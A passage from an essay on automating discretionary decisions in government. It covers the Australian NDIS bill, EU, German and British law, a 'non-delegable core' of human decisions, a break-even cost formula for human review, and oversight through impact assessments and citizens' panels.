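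These principles leave parliament free to automate discretion, and in 2026 the government introduced a bill to do so in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for the support of about 774,000 disabled Australians. As introduced, the bill let the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. The minister could extend the power to any other part of the scheme's legislation without a new Act, and only the chief executive personally could replace a program's wrong decision with a right one.

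Parliament passed an amended NDIS bill on 19 August 2026 (NDIS, 2026). *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes an amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This lets people find out about an arrangement in advance but gives them little chance to change it.

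### When a person only signs

Most of these rules depend on whether a human took the decision, so an agency can avoid some of them by having an official sign it. Section 35a does not apply if an official approves the machine's proposal. German law separately requires her to use her discretion, and a court can cancel her decision if she did not. But the claimant would have to show that she never considered his case, and the file may contain only her approval.

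The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, though it remains unclear how strongly staff must rely on the score.

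Under the British articles, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that Article 22D lets a minister define by regulation. In *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Burges Salmon expects questions about how far a human must be "in the loop". The safeguards in Article 22C cover only solely automated decisions, so if an agency persuades a court that its official's thirty-second glance was meaningful, the claimant loses the right under that article to have a person review the decision.

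Brennan and colleagues argue that involving a person makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. In Australian aged care, assessors interviewed older people and entered the answers into a program that set the level of funding. According to Brennan and colleagues, the assessors had to accept the result. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says that pressure from the Senate led the government to allow corrections, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

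An agency could test whether its officials can and do reject wrong recommendations. It could give them some recommendations it knows are wrong, stop these from taking effect, and count how many the officials catch. If they approve 95 of 100 planted mistakes, their review gives people little protection. The number of correct recommendations they reject would matter too, since reviewers can make decisions worse.

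### Which decisions should stay with people?

Legal limits on automation show where a legislature drew the line, but they do not always give a reason that would help with the next case. Young, Bullock and Lecy consider how uncertain a task is and how much people disagree about its goals. If both are low, an official has little need for discretion. If the facts are uncertain but people agree on the goal, a machine's prediction may help her. If people disagree about the goal, better prediction does not settle which goal to pursue.

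Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a *non-delegable core* of decisions that a state may not hand to machines, however good the machines become. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or check the results afterwards.

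Engin and colleagues, like Schmitz and Bryson, base their argument on responsibility. They think citizens can accept a government's authority only if they can trace each decision to someone the public can punish or remove. Weizenbaum held that computers lacked the wisdom and compassion for certain choices, but Engin and colleagues leave open how good a machine's decisions might be. They also describe a paradox in which officials face more pressure to defer to a system as it improves, because disagreeing with it becomes harder to justify.

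Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that writing the program's rules is already a human decision. They reply that no rule can settle the decisions in the core beforehand. The second is that one AI could check another, and they reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that an algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but say that it improves the system's output without making anyone answerable for it.

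The first reply works for only one of their four criteria, moral judgements that resist rules. A decision can be coercive and still follow from a rule that leaves no room for judgement, as when a driver owes a fixed penalty for parking overnight on a clearway.

Three decisions show where the proposals agree and differ. The comparison below applies section 35a as a general test, regardless of which law would govern each case.

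| Test | Parking fine | Disability benefit | Child-removal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discretion or margin of assessment | Machine, if the penalty is fixed | Depends on how the law defines need | Person |
| Low uncertainty and agreed goals | Machine | Machine for routine checks, person for assessing need | Person |
| Outside the non-delegable core | Person, on a literal reading | Person | Person |

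A driver might stop on the clearway because his passenger is having a heart attack. A camera can establish where the car was and for how long, and the council could leave an official to decide whether to cancel the fine if the driver objects. The first two tests allow this split, but the core rules it out if coercive power is enough to bring a decision inside it, because a review after the event would come too late. Engin and colleagues probably do not want an official to decide every parking fine, but they leave the exact boundary in each field for later work.

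They add a second level to the core, and this level suits parking better. It covers decisions that matter little individually but a great deal together, and it calls for continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern. Their main example is online content moderation. A council that put nearly all its cameras in one poor district would create the same kind of problem, and no single driver's appeal would reveal it.

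The disability benefit is the hardest of the three. A program can check a claimant's age and address. But suppose the law grants money to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres. This rule leaves no formal discretion, so the German test would permit full automation, but a woman with multiple sclerosis might manage the distance on Monday and not on Thursday. If the law grants "reasonable" support instead, officials also have to decide how much help the public owes her. Young, Bullock and Lecy's criteria cover both difficulties. Engin and colleagues include individual welfare decisions among those that can fall in the core. Placing her claim there would protect her from refusal by a machine but might make her wait for an official to approve an obvious claim. Brennan and colleagues would let a program exercise discretion when the result clearly benefits the person, which is similar to the proposal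 to have people review only refusals.

Under every test, a person should decide whether to remove a child from their family. The facts are uncertain because the court has to forecast what will happen in the home. People disagree about how much risk justifies separating a family, and the family cannot get back the years spent apart.

### A break-even test

None of these tests specifies how much worse than a program officials can be before a government should replace them. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get 12% wrong, a program would get 8% wrong, and each error does $500 of harm on average. The program would make 4,000 fewer errors a year, preventing $2 million of harm. If the government keeps its officials anyway, it is valuing human decisions at $20 or more per claim.

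In general, if officials' error rate is *h*, the machine's is *m* and the average harm of an error is *L*, the break-even value of a human decision is

(*h* − *m*) × *L*

In this example, the figure is 0.04 × $500 = $20. If an official's decision also costs $15 more than the program's, the figure rises to $35. A minister who thinks $35 is a fair price for a claimant's chance to deal with a person can say so, and voters can disagree.

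The formula assumes that the machine's errors are as harmful as the officials' errors, which may be false. The officials' 12,000 errors cost $6 million in total. If the machine's 8,000 errors cost more than $750 each on average, they do more harm overall, and the officials are the better choice even if nobody cares who decides. This could happen if the officials mostly made small miscalculations while the machine cut off people with complicated lives.

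An average can also hide two quite different groups of claims.

| | Officials' errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 ordinary claims | 10,500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 unusual claims | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| All claims | 12,000 | 8,000 |

The break-even value for ordinary claims is about $31. Officials are more accurate on unusual claims, so keeping them there adds no errors. A government that valued a human decision at $25 would keep officials for every claim if it looked only at the average break-even value of $20. If it used the table, it would automate the ordinary claims and give the unusual ones to officials, which would reduce the total to 6,500 errors. The agency would have to recognise unusual claims before deciding them, and it would miss some.

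In the other two cases, the same gap of 4 percentage points means that keeping officials implies valuing a human decision at $2 if a wrong parking fine does $50 of harm, and at $20,000 if a wrong decision about removing a child does $500,000 of harm. High stakes are a reason to want a responsible person in charge, but they also make that person's extra mistakes more harmful, and the non-delegable core reflects only the first point.

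For child removal, though, nobody knows the gap, because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to the children a court removed (the selective labels problem). An agency that cannot measure *h* and *m* cannot use a calculation to justify replacing its officials.

### Rights as fixed constraints

Many people will object that a hearing is a right and that rights have no price. Their worry is partly practical. Suppose a government values a human decision at $30 and keeps its officials because the break-even figure is $20. The supplier then cuts the program's error rate to 4%, which raises the break-even figure to $40. The government switches to the program, and claimants lose their right to a hearing because the software was updated.

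A legislature can prevent a right from being traded for accuracy by making it a fixed constraint. The agency then looks for the option with the lowest expected harm among those that respect the constraint. For a disability benefit, the law might forbid the agency to refuse a claim until an official with the power to grant it has read it, or to stop a payment until the claimant has had 14 days to reply. Within those limits, the agency could automate whatever works best.

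A constraint still costs money, and the government can publish the amount. If the program proposes 30,000 refusals a year and each one takes $25 of an official's time to read, the first rule costs $750,000 a year. The government can keep the right it protects even if this cost doubles, though voters may want to know when that happens.

Constraints can conflict, as when parents have a strong claim to a hearing before the state takes their child, but the child is in immediate danger and has an equally clear need to be removed at once. A legislature can rank the two claims in advance, for example by allowing an emergency removal if a judge hears the parents within days. The legislature also has to fund the safeguards it promises. If an agency must have people read 30,000 refusals but has staff for only 10,000, officials will end up signing refusals they haven't read.

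The wording of a law also affects how accurate decisions are. A law can leave the final decision on child removal to a judge and still let her see a machine's forecast. Banning the forecast as well might protect her authority but harm children whom better information would have helped.

### Who sets the terms?

Legislatures have the strongest claim to make these choices, because voters can remove their members and courts can enforce what they write. They do not always give automation much attention. Brennan and colleagues note that by 2024 Australian statutes contained 46 provisions letting computers make decisions, many without any safeguards. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) describes the NDIS bill as aimed mainly at slowing the growth of spending and participant numbers, with automation as one change among many. The government introduced the bill on 14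 May 2026. A Senate committee had until 16 June to report, and the Senate rejected an attempt to extend the deadline to August. Even so, the inquiry brought the clause on discretion into public view before the vote, which would not have happened if the agency had simply bought the software.

Impact assessments can add detail that a general law lacks. Canada's federal government requires departments to complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system and to publish the result. The answers put the system on one of four levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Delegation then follows a rule that outsiders can check. But departments assess their own systems, so a department that plays down the harm may also escape the requirement for a human decision.

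Britain has relied more on publishing records. Central departments have had to describe their algorithmic tools under a common standard since 2024. In a House of Lords debate that December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a minister promised more records within weeks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 on the website in January 2025. The debate concerned a bill by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would legally require public authorities to carry out impact assessments. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that the government had "reservations" and thought its existing and planned measures were enough. The small number of records makes that hard to accept. An assessment can also come early enough to stop a tool, whereas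 a record tends to describe one that an agency has already chosen.

Citizens' panels involve people who will live with the decisions. In 2019 two British juries, each of 18 people, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or give explanations for its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors mostly put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant, but gave explanations more weight for hiring and for offering offenders rehabilitation. Ordinary people can evidently distinguish between kinds of decision when they have time to think, but 36 jurors cannot show what the whole country would choose.

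The effect of such advice depends on the politicians who receive it. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and two thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them.

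Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and took unusual care to check it for bias. The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications in 2023. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later reported that the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors and that bias had reappeared, and the city abandoned it. These results do not prove that the council's moral objections were right, but they show that the people it represented had good reason to doubt the designers' expectations. The council had no power to stop the trial. A legislature could give a body like this the right to a published answer to its advice before any system goes live, and require elected politicians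 to vote if the agency wants to proceed against that advice.
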